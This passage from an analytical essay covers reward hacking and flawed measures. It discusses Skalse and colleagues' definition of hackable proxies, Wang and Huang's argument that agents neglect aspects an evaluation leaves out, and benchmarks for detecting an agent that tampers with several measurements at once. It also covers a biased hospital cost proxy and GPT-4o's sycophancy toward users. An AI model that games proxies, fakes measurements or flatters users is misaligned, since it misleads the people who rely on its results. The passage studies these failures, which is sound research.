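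$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would look like an improvement but make things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though they are worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe if the robot can't partly clean a room, because no set of clean rooms can then score higher than another while being worth less.

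This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. Tossing a coin and cleaning only the attic if it lands heads has an expected proxy score of 0.5 and an expected true value of 0.5, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. This holds even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. For any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial.

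A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also covers excellent policies that score badly on the proxy, and training may never reach these. The researchers remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Like the theorem on corrupted rewards, the definition takes the true reward as given, so someone who has only the proxy's scores can't use it to tell whether the proxy is hackable.

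### Whether reward hacking is unavoidable

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that some reward hacking is inevitable. For their central result, they assume that good work has several aspects, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has limited effort. They also assume that extra effort on any aspect brings diminishing returns.

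Let $w_i$ be how much the designers value aspect $i$ and $r_i$ how much the evaluation rewards it. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, stands for how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the designers' real goal. The agent then behaves as if the value of each aspect were

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

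Aspects outside the evaluation lose the most weight, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

The health assistant illustrates how large the loss can be. Its designers value clarity and safety equally but measure only clarity. Let the quality of each be the square root of the effort spent on it, and let $r$ and both values of $w$ be 1. The best division of effort is then half and half. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the assistant spends 80 per cent of its effort on clarity, and the total value is about 5 per cent below its maximum. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, it spends 99 per cent on clarity, and the loss is about 23 per cent. The theorem guarantees some loss, but designers may find 5 per cent acceptable.

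The claim that fewer dimensions always cause distortion is also too strong. If designers value clarity and safety equally, a single score that adds the two has one dimension fewer than the goal, but an assistant that maximised it would still divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang object that a single score leaves most directions of quality uncontrolled, but when the score equals the overall value to the designers, changes in those directions don't affect that value. Their proof excludes such a score by assuming that some aspects of quality don't affect the score. It therefore shows that agents neglect valuable things that an evaluation leaves out. This result is less surprising, but it applies to most real evaluations, because writing a complete score would require knowing everything that matters and how much.

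Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents get more tools. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one thing to check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 20 tools require 210. A team that can do five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with 10 tools but only 48 per cent with 20. The trend is plausible, but the percentages depend on how quality is divided into aspects, which Wang and Huang agree is up to the analyst.

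They name formal verification as a possible exception, because an evaluation there might cover everything. This fits a user who wants any valid proof of a particular statement, but not one who also wants the proof to be understandable to people.

### Faking several measurements at once

One defence against a bad measure is to use several that rest on different assumptions, as the makers of thermometers did in the process Chang calls epistemic iteration. Agreement between measures may be weaker evidence in training than in thermometry, because a capable agent might learn to influence all the measurements together.

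*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for studying cases where a measure and its outcome diverge. In one dataset, short computer programs describe a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector each act on the vault, and three measurements then check for signs of the diamond. Sometimes all three are positive even though the diamond is gone. The researchers wanted a detector that could recognise these cases without seeing the right answers during training. Among the harder training examples with three positive measurements, the diamond was gone in one in five.

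Detection relied partly on a trusted set of simple examples, which people understood well enough to know that the measurements were right. It also relied on the model's own knowledge, since a model that accurately predicts a faked reading may represent internally how it was faked. Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but fell short of the maximum possible performance. They built the tampering into the examples instead of training a model to tamper, so their results may not carry over to an agent that invents its own methods.

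Much of what this approach needs from an evaluator goes into choosing the trusted set. Three positive readings look the same in a trusted case and a faked one, so people have to decide which cases to trust by understanding the actions that led to the readings.

### What the finders knew

A defender of learning from outcomes can reply that people found these failures by looking at more outcomes. They found the fault in the cost measure by checking medical records, which showed that a Black patient with a given score had one more chronic condition than a white patient with the same score. Nobody had worked that out from first principles. They found the fault in the thumbs-up reward through complaints from users. Both cases are good evidence that outcomes can correct a measure.

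But Obermeyer and his colleagues had to know a lot before they could learn from the records. They knew that the hospital was using cost to stand for need, and that spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. They also knew to compare patients by race. Cost and illness are closely related in patients as a whole, so a comparison that ignored race would have looked reassuring. The team had good reason to compare by race because other researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care for the same needs.

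GPT-4o's users needed much less theory, because anyone who knows what flattery is could recognise it without a researcher telling them where to look. This is the defender's best case, because the evidence reached OpenAI without a search. Even so, the company had favourable ratings from some users and complaints from others, and had to decide which to believe. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. A company that wanted to sell a flattering companion could have treated the same complaints as a matter of taste.

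Software could do some of the searching by comparing every measure with every other. A hospital with 100 measures has 4,950 pairs to compare, or 49,500 comparisons if patients are grouped in ten different ways. Most pairs would disagree somewhere, since few of them measure the same thing. Cost and illness would be among them, but only someone who knew that cost was standing in for illness would see their disagreement as an error.

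The algorithm's manufacturer presumably had most of the necessary data before Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it. It then repeated their analysis on nearly 3.7 million of its own patient records and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess to 7,758.
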